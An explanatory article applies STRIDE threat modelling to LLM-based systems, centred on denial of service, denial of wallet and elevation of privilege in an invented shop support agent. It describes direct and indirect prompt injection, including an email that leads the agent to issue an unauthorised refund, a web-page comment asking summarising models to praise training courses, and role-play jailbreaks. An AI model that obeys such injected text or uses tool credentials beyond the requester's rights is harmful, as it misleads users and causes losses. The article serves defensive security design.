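# Threat modelling AI systems with STRIDE: denial of service and elevation of privilege

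## What STRIDE asks and what a language model adds

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to find out how somebody could attack it, ideally while the design is still easy to change. STRIDE, one of its oldest tools, is a list of six kinds of threat (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege) that engineers consider for each part of a design. Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its legitimate users, too slow for them to use, or too expensive to keep running. Elevation of privilege means gaining the ability to do something the system's access rules do not allow. Both take unfamiliar forms when the system contains a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

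### Four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who used to work on threat modelling at Microsoft, developed four questions between 2006 and 2014 that cover the whole practice. A team first asks "What are we working on?", usually sketching the system to answer it, and then "What can go wrong?". For each threat it finds, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?". Finally, it reviews the work and asks "Did we do a good job?"

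In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) asks people not to rephrase the questions, even though their wording looks casual. "What are we building?" would lead a team to analyse the entire product, including old parts that are now hard to change. "How are we going to fix it?" would leave out accepting the risk, passing it to somebody else, or dropping the feature. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the team found real problems and whether the effort was worth it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by a group of practitioners, uses "a good enough job" instead. Shostack grants that this suits organisations that are just starting, but finds "good enough" hard to assess over the long run.

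In an invented example, a shop runs a support agent, called the shop assistant, for logged-in customers. The shop rents the assistant's model from a provider at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The assistant also has tools, which are functions that run outside the model when it outputs a request for them. These let the assistant search help pages and customer emails, read orders, issue refunds and send email.

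That roughly answers "What are we working on?", and a few answers to "What can go wrong?" come to mind straight away. Somebody might get a refund they are not owed, or run up the shop's bill. As Hernan, Lambert and colleagues explain in *Threat Modeling*, a team that stops there finds only the threats that its members know about and happen to remember that day.

### Six prompts for finding threats

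In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack recalls that when he and Bruce Schneier analysed smart cards in the late 1990s, they wrote as experts who had thought hard and wanted to share their results. Their writing did not show readers how to find more problems themselves. On 1 April 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published a paper in an internal Microsoft journal that Shostack calls the first to give structure to the search for threats, although people outside Microsoft could not read it for more than a decade.

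Kohnfelder and Garg wrote *The threats to our products* (1999) to get Microsoft's product teams to use the six categories during design. They also distinguished three terms that people still mix up. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, and an attack is an action that exploits the weakness. In the shop, the threat is a refund paid to the wrong person. The vulnerability is the lack of code to check that an order belongs to the customer who is asking, and the attack is typing in a stranger's order number.

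Microsoft later built threat modelling into its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of processes for products with significant security or privacy risks. By 2008, the company's method was to diagram how data flows and then apply STRIDE to each element, in a form that people without security training could use (Shostack, 2008, *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*).

In 2006, Hernan and colleagues paired each threat with the security property it violates. The table lists their pairs, with the properties paraphrased and examples from the shop.

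| Threat | Property it violates | What the property means | Example in the shop assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The system has established who its users are | Somebody logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only the right people change data, and only in appropriate ways | Somebody alters the address on a stored order |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can do something and later deny it | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and no log settles the matter |
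| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Data reaches only the people meant to have it | The assistant quotes one customer's email to another |
| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when needed and performs acceptably | A few enormous requests leave everyone else waiting |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | The system explicitly allows or denies each user access to a resource | A customer obtains a refund on somebody else's order |

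The STRIDE categories overlap. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, an attacker deletes a salesperson's machine from a list, and the salesperson can no longer register sales. That could count as denial of service, but they classify it as tampering and advise readers not to worry about the label. This is sensible, since the purpose of the categories is to help people identify threats and write them down.

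Availability requires a system to be ready and to perform acceptably, so a support agent that takes four minutes to reply has failed even if it never goes down. Kohnfelder and Garg include crashes among the causes of denial of service, but most of the causes they list exhaust a resource, such as endless loops that use up processor time, files that fill the storage, and even unwanted use of printer paper. They wrote that denial of service is among the hardest threats to address, and that in many cases a team may reasonably leave it alone as long as it identifies the threat and gives its reasons. Hernan and colleagues suggest deciding which threats to address based on the business goal at stake; for example, an unreachable sales server matters most on the last day of a quarter.

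The 1999 list of exhaustible resources does not include money. A flood of traffic would slow down a server that the customer already owned, but it would not produce a bill. The shop pays for its assistant by the token, so an attacker can run up its bill while the assistant stays up and answers promptly. This form of denial of service is called denial of wallet. If the shop switches the assistant off when the month's budget runs out, its customers lose access, which is ordinary denial of service.

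Authorization concerns authority, the set of actions that a person, program or credential has permission to perform. Kohnfelder and Garg describe its violation in a strong sense, where the attacker takes over the entire system, and a weaker one, where the attacker has "more privilege than should properly be granted". The weaker sense is the useful one here. The shop assistant has no administrator role to take over, but a customer who gets a refund on a stranger's order has still gone beyond what the rules allow. If the shop never decided who may receive which refunds, there is no definite rule to violate, and the team has found a gap in its answer to "What are we working on?".

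Language models bring back two of the 1999 examples of elevation of privilege in a new form. In the first, a buffer overrun, a program copies input into a stretch of memory that is too short for it, the excess lands where the machine looks for its next instructions, and the attacker's data runs as code. The second is missing impersonation. A server that handles a client's request should take on that client's identity so that the operating system can check the client's rights. A server that skips this step acts with its own, larger rights on behalf of whoever sent the request.

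Elevation of privilege can also make denial of service worse. Kohnfelder and Garg note that an attacker who gains privilege may also gain a larger resource quota, and so can exhaust more resources.

### How a model serves a request

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces further tokens one at a time, each depending on everything before it. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. The model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the program around it must supply, with each call, any text the answer should depend on.

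That text has several sources, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual ones in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions in ordinary language about what the application is for. The program may add retrieved documents, which it looks up when the request arrives. The text also includes the user's own words and the results of any tools.

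Suppose a customer of the shop asks where her order is. The token counts below are invented but plausible.

1. The shop's program joins the system prompt, a description of the tools and the customer's question into 2,000 tokens and sends them to the model.
2. The model returns 50 tokens that name the order-reading tool and an order number. This is a tool call. It is only text, and nothing has happened yet.
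3. The program recognises the request and queries the order database, using a credential that belongs to the shop. The record comes to 450 tokens.
4. The program appends the tool call and the record to the earlier text and sends all 2,500 tokens to the model.
5. The model returns an answer of 150 tokens with no tool call in it, so the program shows the answer to the customer and stops.

The two calls used 4,500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which cost 0.9 and 0.2 cents at the shop's prices, or 1.1 cents in all. An agent is a program that repeats steps 2 to 4 for as long as the model's output contains another tool call. The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, unless the developer adds a limit. It depends on the model's output, which depends on its input.

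### Two facts that disturb the method

The cost of a request depends on its content. Suppose the next customer types a question as short as the last one, but asks for a summary of every email she has sent to the shop. The first call is the same size as before. The search tool then returns 97,950 tokens of old emails, the second call has 100,000 tokens of input, and the summary is 2,000 tokens long. The request costs about 22 cents in total, roughly twenty times as much as the order query. Her request is legitimate, and a limit on requests per minute would count it the same as the order query.

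Inputs that use unusually large amounts of computing resources predate language models. Loops were on the 1999 list, and one database query can use a thousand times as many resources as another. In older software, such an input usually had to hit a flaw or an unusually heavy function, but with a language model a plain sentence can have the same effect while every component works as designed.

A language model also receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Older software has had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database command into a form field and a carelessly written program includes it in its own command to the database. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David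 C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix can't be applied to language models. Commands have no separate place inside the model, which predicts the next token from all the tokens it receives, whether they come from the system prompt, the customer's question or a stranger's email.

This is awkward for elevation of privilege, because authorization depends on knowing who is asking. GTKlondike, in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early attempt to apply STRIDE to such a system, concluded that models have no concept of authorization and that the controls must therefore be outside them. The same exercise set denial of service aside by assumption. Testing is also harder, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out. One safe response is therefore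 weak evidence that the system is safe.

STRIDE remains useful. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) still applies it to the whole system, including the language model, but offers a separate list for threats specific to the model. His list is one of several such adaptations.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is direct when the attacker is the person using the system. Shostack imagines an employee who submits a hotel bill as an expense claim, along with a fond story about a grandmother who always found it better to approve such things than to argue. He expects the claim to be approved if a model decides on claims and nothing else checks them.

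Indirect prompt injection arrives in material that the system reads for someone other than the attacker, such as a document, a web page or a tool result. Shostack's website contains a comment in which he asks any language model that summarises the page to speak well of his training courses. He can influence the summary without interacting with the reader's chatbot. NIST adds that the victim is often the system's legitimate user, and that a brief injected text can still start the model on a long, looping task. In the shop, someone without an account could therefore run up the bill by sending an email.

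Developers can mark untrusted text as untrusted, train models to give priority to the system prompt, and run detectors over the input. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have, so they make an attack less likely but cannot rule it out. He thinks a complete fix may never come, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can always trick into misusing its position. Shostack calls the problem currently unsolvable. These are expert judgements rather than proofs. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its language-model list in August 2026 for the third time running, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. The mechanism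 is reason enough for a designer to plan for prompt injection, though how often it will happen to a given organisation is much less certain.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse or that its usage policy prohibits. For example, a provider trains its model not to swear at people. A customer then asks for a short play in which a foul-mouthed parrot reviews her order, and the model writes the parrot's lines with the swearing included. NIST lists this kind of role-play as a standard jailbreak technique.

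People use the two terms loosely, and specialists disagree about how they relate. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection; the 2025 edition places both under direct prompting attacks. It helps to ask whose rule the input has broken. The parrot breaks a rule about what the model may say to anyone, while the expense claim gets round an employer's rule about what it will pay for. One message can break both sorts of rule, as when a customer gets the model to write abuse and then email it to another customer from the shop's address.

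## Drawing the system, its trust boundaries and its budgets

Before a team applies STRIDE, it usually answers "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five kinds of element. A process receives data and changes it or passes it on, as a web service does. A data store keeps data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is anything outside the team's direct control, such as a user or another company's service. Data flows connect these parts, and a trust boundary marks where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts differently.

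Microsoft's *Security Briefs* suggests drawing the system on a whiteboard, with circles for code, boxes for anything outside the system, drums for storage and dotted lines for trust boundaries. The arrows show where data goes, which may not match how programs call each other, as Microsoft's *threat modeling once again* points out. For example, the shop's agent program calls the search tool, so a programmer might draw a single arrow towards the tool. That would leave out the text coming back from the tool, which could carry a prompt injection.

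Shostack thinks ordinary data flow diagrams can show language models without new symbols. For denial of service and elevation of privilege, though, the team needs facts that these diagrams often leave out: who can write the text in each flow, whose credential each tool runs on, and who pays for each metered part. These facts are easier to fit into a table. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* presents a diagram as a table, with one row for each flow.

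### The shop assistant's data flows

A customer types a question into the web front end, which checks the login and passes the question and the customer's account number to the agent program. Inside the agent program, a prompt builder assembles the text for each call to the model, and a tool dispatcher runs any tool named in the model's output.

The document store holds the shop's help pages and every email sent to its support address. A separate database holds the orders. The model's provider charges each call to the shop's billing account.

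| Flow | What it carries | Who can write the text |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to front end to agent program | The question and the account number | The customer, or anybody with the customer's password, writes the question; only the front end writes the number |
| Staff and outside senders to document store | Help pages and emails | Staff write the help pages; anybody with an email address can write the emails |
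| Document store to search tool to agent program | Search results | Staff and anybody with an email address |
| Order database to order tool to agent program | An order record | The shop's software, and the customer who placed the order in fields such as the delivery note |
| Agent program to model | System prompt, tool descriptions, conversation, tool results | The shop's developers and everybody above |
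| Model to agent program | An answer or a tool call | The model generates it, under the influence of everybody whose text it received |
| Agent program to tools | Search terms, an order number, a refund amount, or an email and its recipient | As for the model's output |
| Agent program to front end to customer | The answer | As for the model's output |
| Model provider to billing account | Token counts and charges | Only the provider writes them, but everybody whose text reaches the model affects their size |

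A stranger's email and the developers' system prompt end up in the same data flow, from the agent program to the model. The email may have been in the store for months, and the customer whose question retrieves it may never have heard of the sender.

### Whose credential each tool uses

The agent program can run the tools because the shop has given it service credentials, which belong to a program rather than a person. The table compares what each credential permits with what the shop's rules allow the customer in the conversation to do.

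| Tool | Credential | What the credential permits | What the customer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | Service credential for the document store | Read every help page and every email | Read help pages and their own emails |
| Read orders | Service credential for the order database | Read any order | Read their own orders |
| Issue refunds | One service credential for the payment system | Refund any order up to $500 | Act only on their own orders |
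| Send email | The shop's mail account | Send any message to any address | Receive replies at their own address |

Every refund request uses the same credential, so the payment system can't distinguish one customer's request from another's. It will refuse a $501 refund because of the amount, but it can't block an $80 refund that a customer requests on someone else's order. Only the agent program has both the order number and the account number, and it doesn't currently check that they match.

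The difference between the last two columns shows the team where to look for elevation of privilege. Shostack warns that a model running with a credential can do whatever that credential permits, and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to write down tool permissions while designing the system. For the refund tool, the team only has to ask the developer who set up the payment system which account the program logs in with.

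### Who pays and who shares

The diagram should show the shop's budgets and quotas, because an attacker can exhaust either one. A budget limits how much the shop spends, usually over a month, while a quota limits how much of a service the shop can use, often over a minute or a day.

| Metered part | Who pays | Who shares the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Rented model | The shop, by the token, through the billing account | All customers, and any other program that uses the shop's account with the provider |
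| Agent program | The shop, for its servers | All customers in a conversation at that moment |
| Search tool and document store | The shop | All customers, and staff who search the same store |
| Email tool | The shop | All customers, and the order confirmations that go out from the same mail account |

Suppose the provider allows the shop a million input tokens a minute. An order query like the one in the previous section uses 4,500, so the quota is enough for about 220 of them. The request to summarise old emails uses 102,000, so ten of those would exhaust the quota, and everybody else would have to wait for the next minute. The ten requests would cost a little over $2, which is too little to notice on the monthly bill.

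The email row contains a less obvious threat. If somebody gets the assistant to send enough messages to reach the mail account's daily limit, the shop's order confirmations stop too, even though the assistant itself may still be working.

### Where the boundaries go

Microsoft's older guidance puts a trust boundary wherever one component doesn't trust another, which is always true when their privileges differ and sometimes true when they have the same privileges. The shop's document store, for example, may run with the same permissions as the agent program, but strangers wrote many of the emails in it. The team should therefore draw a boundary between retrieved text and the agent program.

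Microsoft advises treating prompt assembly in AI systems as its own security boundary, because assumptions about trust build up unnoticed as a program fetches, transforms and reuses text.

Another boundary belongs between the model's output and the tools, because the model has no privileges in the shop's systems but the dispatcher holds the credentials for all four tools. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agent programs, places separate boundaries at the prompt builder and the tool dispatcher because an attacker's data crosses them at different points and a different component handles it at each. A single boundary around the whole agent program would hide these differences. Labelling an email as untrusted when it enters the prompt does not establish that an order requested three steps later belongs to the customer who is asking.

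The team also needs a boundary between one customer's session and another's, even though both customers have the same privileges and use the same program. The obvious danger is that text from one conversation appears in the other. Customers also share a token quota, so one customer could use up the tokens that the others need even if the shop keeps every conversation separate.

The diagram keeps the usual trust boundaries between the customer and the front end and between the shop and its provider. It should not show a boundary inside the model between the system prompt and the customer's question, because the model doesn't keep the two apart.

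### A diagram of a healthcare assistant

Published diagrams of this kind are still rare. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, a 2025 conference paper by Nagaraja and Bahsi, diagrams an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The diagram has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. A web application receives the question, a task planner uses the model to work out a strategy, and a task executor fetches patient records and calls outside services such as a translator.

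Nagaraja and Bahsi based the design on an open-source health agent that reaches its model through a provider, but assumed that the hospital would run a downloaded model on its own computers. This assumption changes which threats the team looks for, because they used a form of STRIDE that assigns threats by element type. A process can face all six threats, a data store can't face spoofing or elevation of privilege, and the concerns for an external entity are spoofing and repudiation. They drew the model as a process because it actively handles requests and they controlled it. They note that a model behind a provider's interface would have been an external entity.

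The shop rents its model, so a team that followed this rule mechanically would not look for denial of service or elevation of privilege at the model itself. It would have to look for denial of service in the flows in and out of the model and in the billing account, and for elevation of privilege in the dispatcher and the tools. The dispatcher and tools are a better place to look for elevation of privilege anyway, because the credentials are there.

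The study treats components inside the same boundary as trusted and generally leaves them out of the analysis. A follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), assumes that flows within a boundary are secure. The planner and the executor share a boundary, so the instructions that pass between them go unexamined, even though the planner produced them with the model's help. A request for patient records later crosses a boundary and is examined there, but a team that copied this layout could easily miss the step where a model's output becomes an action.

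The diagram has sixteen entities, processes and stores, and none of them is a billing account. The omission makes some sense because a hospital that runs its own model gets no bill for tokens, though the outside translator might well charge for its work. The paper's examples of denial of service are all floods or demanding queries that cause delays or crashes.

### Starting from what is worth protecting

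Nagaraja and Bahsi found that threats listed component by component were usually too abstract to rate, so in the 2026 follow-up they started instead from three goals an attacker might have: interfering with treatment, leaking records, or disrupting access.

Asset-centred threat modelling starts with the defender listing what is worth protecting. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) describes a version developed at Intel. Some assets are valuable in themselves, and others matter because they protect or lead to something else. A thief who wants encrypted personal data must read both the data and the key, and the key is useless without the data. In the shop, the money is valuable in itself, and the refund credential is a way to reach it.

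For each asset, the team records what an adversary could do to it. The usual capabilities are reading and writing, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add a weaker one, contributing, which means adding new material without being able to read or change what is already there. A stranger has only this capability over the shop's document store. The team also lists the minimum capabilities each known attack requires. An attack is in scope only if an adversary could obtain all of them.

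To run up the shop's bill by email, an outsider must be able to add to the document store, and the search tool must pass the email to the model. If the tool returned only help pages, the second requirement would fail, and the team could rule out the attack and record why. When researchers publish a new attack, the team can compare its requirements with the existing list instead of reviewing the whole design again. If the team rents a model it can't inspect, it records its assumptions about the model and the reasons for them, such as the provider's reputation.

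The method depends on the list of assets, and the published lists have gaps for denial of service. Microsoft also recommends starting with assets, and suggests user safety, user trust, the privacy and security of data, and the integrity of instructions and actions, but it doesn't list money or uptime. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through the example of a system that answers questions from a company's documents, and consider whether an adversary could read, write, contribute or execute. None of these capabilities quite covers using up a resource. The shop's team should add "spend" as a capability, and add the billing account, the provider's quota and the mail allowance to its list of assets.

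A team can also combine an asset list with a diagram. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that does this. The user names a key asset and the security property that matters most for it, then draws the system with a library that includes 72 symbols for AI assets. The software then looks up known threats to the items in the drawing.

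There is a little evidence on whether such additions help. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied ThreatFinderAI and two other AI-specific methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and generates market reports. The diagram had ten processes, three of them assisted by a language model, and 27 data flows. All three methods identified denial of service at the same two processes, one that reads PDF attachments and one that writes the reports. None identified excessive agency, which roughly means giving a model more power to act than it should have.

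The special symbols made no difference for these two threats, which fits Shostack's view that ordinary diagrams are enough. ThreatFinderAI covered the widest range of threats overall, and the company's developers rated it highest. But only seven developers took part, they judged the methods from a written report, and ThreatFinderAI was the only method with software support. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mbaka and colleagues in which written descriptions were sometimes more useful than diagrams for checking whether a threat analysis was complete, which gives some support to teams that prefer tables.

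### Who might attack

Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want, and how the system could help them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend considering several adversaries with different levels of access. For the shop assistant, the list might look like this:

- A logged-in customer can type anything into the assistant and may want a refund that the shop doesn't owe.
- Somebody with a customer's stolen password has all of that customer's rights, and the agent program can't tell the difference.
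- An outsider without an account can email the support address and wait for a search to bring up the message.
- An employee can edit the help pages. Some employees can also use the service credentials directly.
- A thief who obtains the shop's credential for the rented model can spend from the billing account without going through the assistant, so no limit in the agent program applies.
- Somebody who breaks into the model provider could change what the model returns. The shop can't inspect the provider's systems and has to record an assumption instead.

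Most of these have counterparts in the healthcare study, where Nagaraja and Bahsi consider malicious users, hijacked accounts, insiders, people who write outside text, and people who steal the credential for a rented model.

Honest customers belong in the analysis too, since Microsoft advises teams to plan for accidental misuse. Ten of them asking for summaries of their old emails in the same minute would affect everyone else just as an attack would.

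### Mistakes and how they show

A common mistake is to draw the model, the agent program and the tools as one trusted box labelled "AI". The diagram then shows only a customer's question going in and a refund coming out, with nowhere to record who wrote the text or which program used the credential. Later, the team lists threats like "the AI gets hacked" and can't assign them to anyone. The healthcare study keeps these parts separate, but it is inconsistent about whether to trust the model's outputs. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume the outputs are trustworthy and leave out users' overreliance on the model, yet their table of boundaries lists data going into and out of the model as untrusted. The shop's team should follow the table and treat data in both directions as untrusted.

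If the diagram omits the billing account, the team will list crashes, floods and delays under denial of service, but no threats that cost money. A quick check is to ask who would get an email if tonight's usage were fifty times the normal amount. If nobody knows, the team has probably left out the account and the person responsible for it.

Missing tool credentials are harder to notice, because the diagram looks complete without them. An arrow runs from the agent program to the refund tool, and everybody assumes that the tool checks the customer's rights. The entry under elevation of privilege is then empty or vague. Asking whose identity each tool acts under usually settles the matter. In the shop, the tools act under the same identity for every customer.

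Some diagrams have no trust boundaries. Shostack describes a student in one of his recent courses who had a language model draw a diagram and called it "pretty good", although it had no boundaries and the class had already discussed why they matter. Shostack tells the story as an example of relying too much on a model, but people also leave out boundaries when they draw diagrams by hand. A team that examines only the flows that cross a boundary will find no threats in such a diagram, and may take the empty list as a sign that the design is safe.

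## Sorting AI threats into denial of service and elevation of privilege

Once the diagram is drawn, the team can ask whether each flow could lead to denial of service or elevation of privilege. To answer, it has to know what counts as each. Several groups have published lists that match attacks on AI systems to the STRIDE categories. Borrowing one would save time, but the lists disagree, mostly because the groups use "availability" and "authorization" to mean different things.

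The oldest list is in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which is guidance for Microsoft's design reviews, written mostly with classifiers in mind. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". For each attack, the guidance gives a severity and a "traditional parallel", the older security problem that the attack most resembles.

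### Useless answers and exhausted resources

Marshall and colleagues compare three attacks to denial of service. In random misclassification, noise in the input makes the model pick any class except the right one. In confidence reduction, crafted inputs make the model less sure of its correct answers, or set off so many false alarms that the people watching can't find the real ones. Marshall and colleagues liken both to "non-persistent" denial of service, roughly the kind that ends when the attack ends. Indiscriminate poisoning spoils the data a model learns from, without aiming at any particular wrong answer. Their example is a company that trains a model on oil-futures data from a trusted website, which an attacker then breaks into. They liken this to "authenticated" denial of service, a term that normally implies the attacker has some recognised access.

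These attacks can make a model's answers worthless without slowing the server down. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) covers this in its definition of availability, which requires a model to compute "useful outputs, clearly distinguishable from random noise". *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, lists seven threats to availability in running systems. Four make the model return useless results and three drain resources. One of those three is "token wasting", a form of denial of wallet in which an attacker runs up paid usage in the victim's name.

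Other schemes focus on resource use. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, translate denial of service as "resource exhaustion", on the grounds that running a model takes far more resources than checking a request. OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications has an entry called Unbounded Consumption, for applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. It covers outages, runaway bills and also the theft of a model by someone who sends it enough queries to build a copy. STRIDE classes that theft as information disclosure, so a team can't put the whole OWASP entry under denial of service.

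The wider reading has some support in the original method, where availability includes acceptable performance. But if every bad answer counts, denial of service would also cover tampering. It helps to ask whether people have lost the service or have received something false from a service that still works. If somebody alters one customer's order and the shop assistant gives her the wrong delivery date, that is tampering, because the assistant still answered her but used false data. If somebody fills the help pages with nonsense and the assistant answers every question about returns with nonsense, that is denial of service, because customers have no working assistant for returns even if the server logs show no fault.

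Mauri and Damiani's analysis shows how easily denial of service can be confused with tampering. They describe an attack that adds random samples to training data until no model trained on it works. They say this attack targets availability, but the table row containing it lists only authenticity and integrity as the properties to protect, and so only spoofing and tampering as the threats. In their case study, a system predicts equipment failures at solar power plants, and an attacker with access to the platform moves the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one. The model's response time doubles and its predictions arrive out of date. They classify this as tampering because the attacker interfered with how the model runs, although the operator loses timely predictions. They also use denial of service so broadly that they apply it to a project's written requirements, citing cases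 where defective requirements led to legal liability.

### Permission to do what?

The schemes differ more widely on elevation of privilege. Marshall and colleagues compare targeted misclassification, in which the attacker makes the model return a wrong class of the attacker's choosing, to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker "is now in control of your model". They say the same of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign because someone has shone coloured light on it. But they introduce this family of attacks by saying that the result isn't necessarily an access violation or elevation of privilege, and may just be poorer classification.

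Controlling a model's output is elevation of privilege only if it lets the attacker do something he wasn't allowed to do. Suppose an intruder gets a face-recognition model to mistake him for the householder. If the model controls the front door, he can enter a house he has no right to enter. If it only sorts holiday photographs, the same mistake puts his picture in the wrong album but gives him no new privileges.

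Mauri and Damiani define authorization as a rule that only authorized parties can present inputs to the model and receive its outputs. This definition suits a private prediction service, whose owner worries about outsiders querying it. It is less useful to the shop, which invites every customer to query its assistant and worries about what they can get it to do.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz reinterpret elevation of privilege as "alignment bypass", meaning getting round a model's safety training. Moia and colleagues count jailbreaks as a loss of integrity, because the model no longer behaves as its developers intended. They reserve elevation of privilege for unauthorized control of the model or of system resources. Which classification fits a given jailbreak depends on what the system lets the jailbroken model do.

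OWASP's Excessive Agency entry, on the same list as Unbounded Consumption, covers systems that give a model more functions, permissions or freedom to act unsupervised than its task requires. Identity and Privilege Abuse, on OWASP's separate list for agents, covers attacks on how agents inherit, delegate and reuse credentials. Both concern power over other systems, which the shop needs to examine. In Kohnfelder and Garg's vocabulary, though, Excessive Agency is a vulnerability, not a threat. For example, the shop's refund credential may stay too powerful for years before anyone exploits it.

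The table sets the schemes beside the original pairing.

| Scheme | What it starts from | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernan and colleagues | The parts of a system diagram | Loss of availability | Loss of authorization |
| Marshall and colleagues | Known attacks on machine learning | Random errors, lowered confidence, indiscriminate poisoning | Control of a particular output |
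| Mauri and Damiani | Assets and the ways they can fail | No useful output | Use of the model by unauthorized parties |
| Moia and colleagues | Published attacks, applied to four example systems | Exhausted resources, flooding, wasted paid usage | Unauthorized control of the model or system resources |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | The six STRIDE categories, each given an AI meaning | Resource exhaustion | Alignment bypass |
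| OWASP | Common risks in applications and agents | Unbounded Consumption | Excessive Agency; Identity and Privilege Abuse |

### One email, several labels

A buyer keeps an $80 item from the shop and emails the support address, including text meant to make the model refund the order. Some weeks later, a second customer asks the assistant about returning a pair of shoes. The search tool retrieves the email, and the model outputs a refund request with the buyer's order number. The dispatcher runs the request with the shop's refund credential, and the payment system pays out. The second customer had no right to refund that order, and the buyer had no right to refund any order.

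Marshall and colleagues didn't have tool-using assistants in mind, so the team would have to look for the nearest entry. The attacker crafted an input that produced the output they wanted, which sounds like targeted misclassification and therefore elevation of privilege, with critical severity. But "neural net reprogramming" fits about as well, since it means using a specially crafted query to make a system do a task its creators didn't intend. Marshall and colleagues treat it as abuse, and expect a company to disable the offender's account rather than open a security incident. If the shop followed that advice carelessly, it would harm the woman with the shoes, because the account in the conversation is hers. Data poisoning doesn't fit, because the model never trains on the email.

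Under Mauri and Damiani's definitions, the email is tampering, since an outsider has added to the information the model uses. Whether it is also elevation of privilege depends on whether the shop regards people who write to its support address as authorized to present inputs to the model. If it does, nobody has exceeded their authorization, even though the email led to an $80 refund. If it doesn't, the violation occurred when the search tool passed the email on, and a harmless email that led to no refund would have violated the same rule.

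Their method works better here than their definitions. It adapts failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to anticipate how a product could fail. For each asset, the team asks what it is supposed to do, what it must not do, and how somebody could misuse it. A developer at the shop would probably say that the refund credential must not refund an order for anyone except the customer who placed it, which describes the threat and suggests the missing check.

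Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a similar case, in which a customer-service chatbot read a malicious email, and classified it as alignment bypass. Their classification would make the shop's email elevation of privilege, but for a reason that doesn't apply, since issuing refunds is the assistant's job and safety training doesn't prevent it. In their test, the model generated a message saying it had made the sender an administrator, but they describe no tool that would have let it do so. Without such a tool, the message would be false and the sender would gain no new access, whereas the refund request in the shop results in a payment.

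Moia and colleagues have two entries that could apply to the shop assistant, and only one includes elevation of privilege. Both involve indirect prompt injection. They file a malicious email read by an agent under tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and rate its severity 7.1 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. They file a malicious web page retrieved by an application under only the first three categories, with a severity of 5.9. They assume that the email leads to remote code execution, whereas the web page only changes how the model behaves. The shop assistant falls between the two, because a change in its behaviour is enough to issue a refund without any new code running. A team that matched its threat to the web page entry would not list elevation of privilege.

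Three OWASP entries apply to the same $80 refund without conflict. Prompt injection covers how the stranger reached the model, Excessive Agency covers why a refund on any order was possible, and Identity and Privilege Abuse covers the shared credential that hid who was asking. But Moia and colleagues tag their email entry with prompt injection alone, and a team that did the same might focus on filtering emails and never look at the credential.

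The original pairing of threats with security properties is the quickest way to classify this incident. Somebody caused a refund that the shop's rules forbid, so authorization failed and the threat is elevation of privilege. The assistant stayed available throughout and the incident used few tokens, so the threat is not denial of service.

### A second list for the model

A team can only apply that pairing to a threat it has thought of. Shostack raised this problem soon after Microsoft's guidance came out, in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). A companion Microsoft paper described adding noise to an X-ray image so that a model reports a normal scan as abnormal, and stated that the attack needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and objected that the attacker would need privileges to get the altered image back into the hospital's image store,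 and that altering it is ordinary tampering. Even so, he didn't expect analysts using STRIDE to find such attacks without special training. He left open whether to teach the attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to make a new list.

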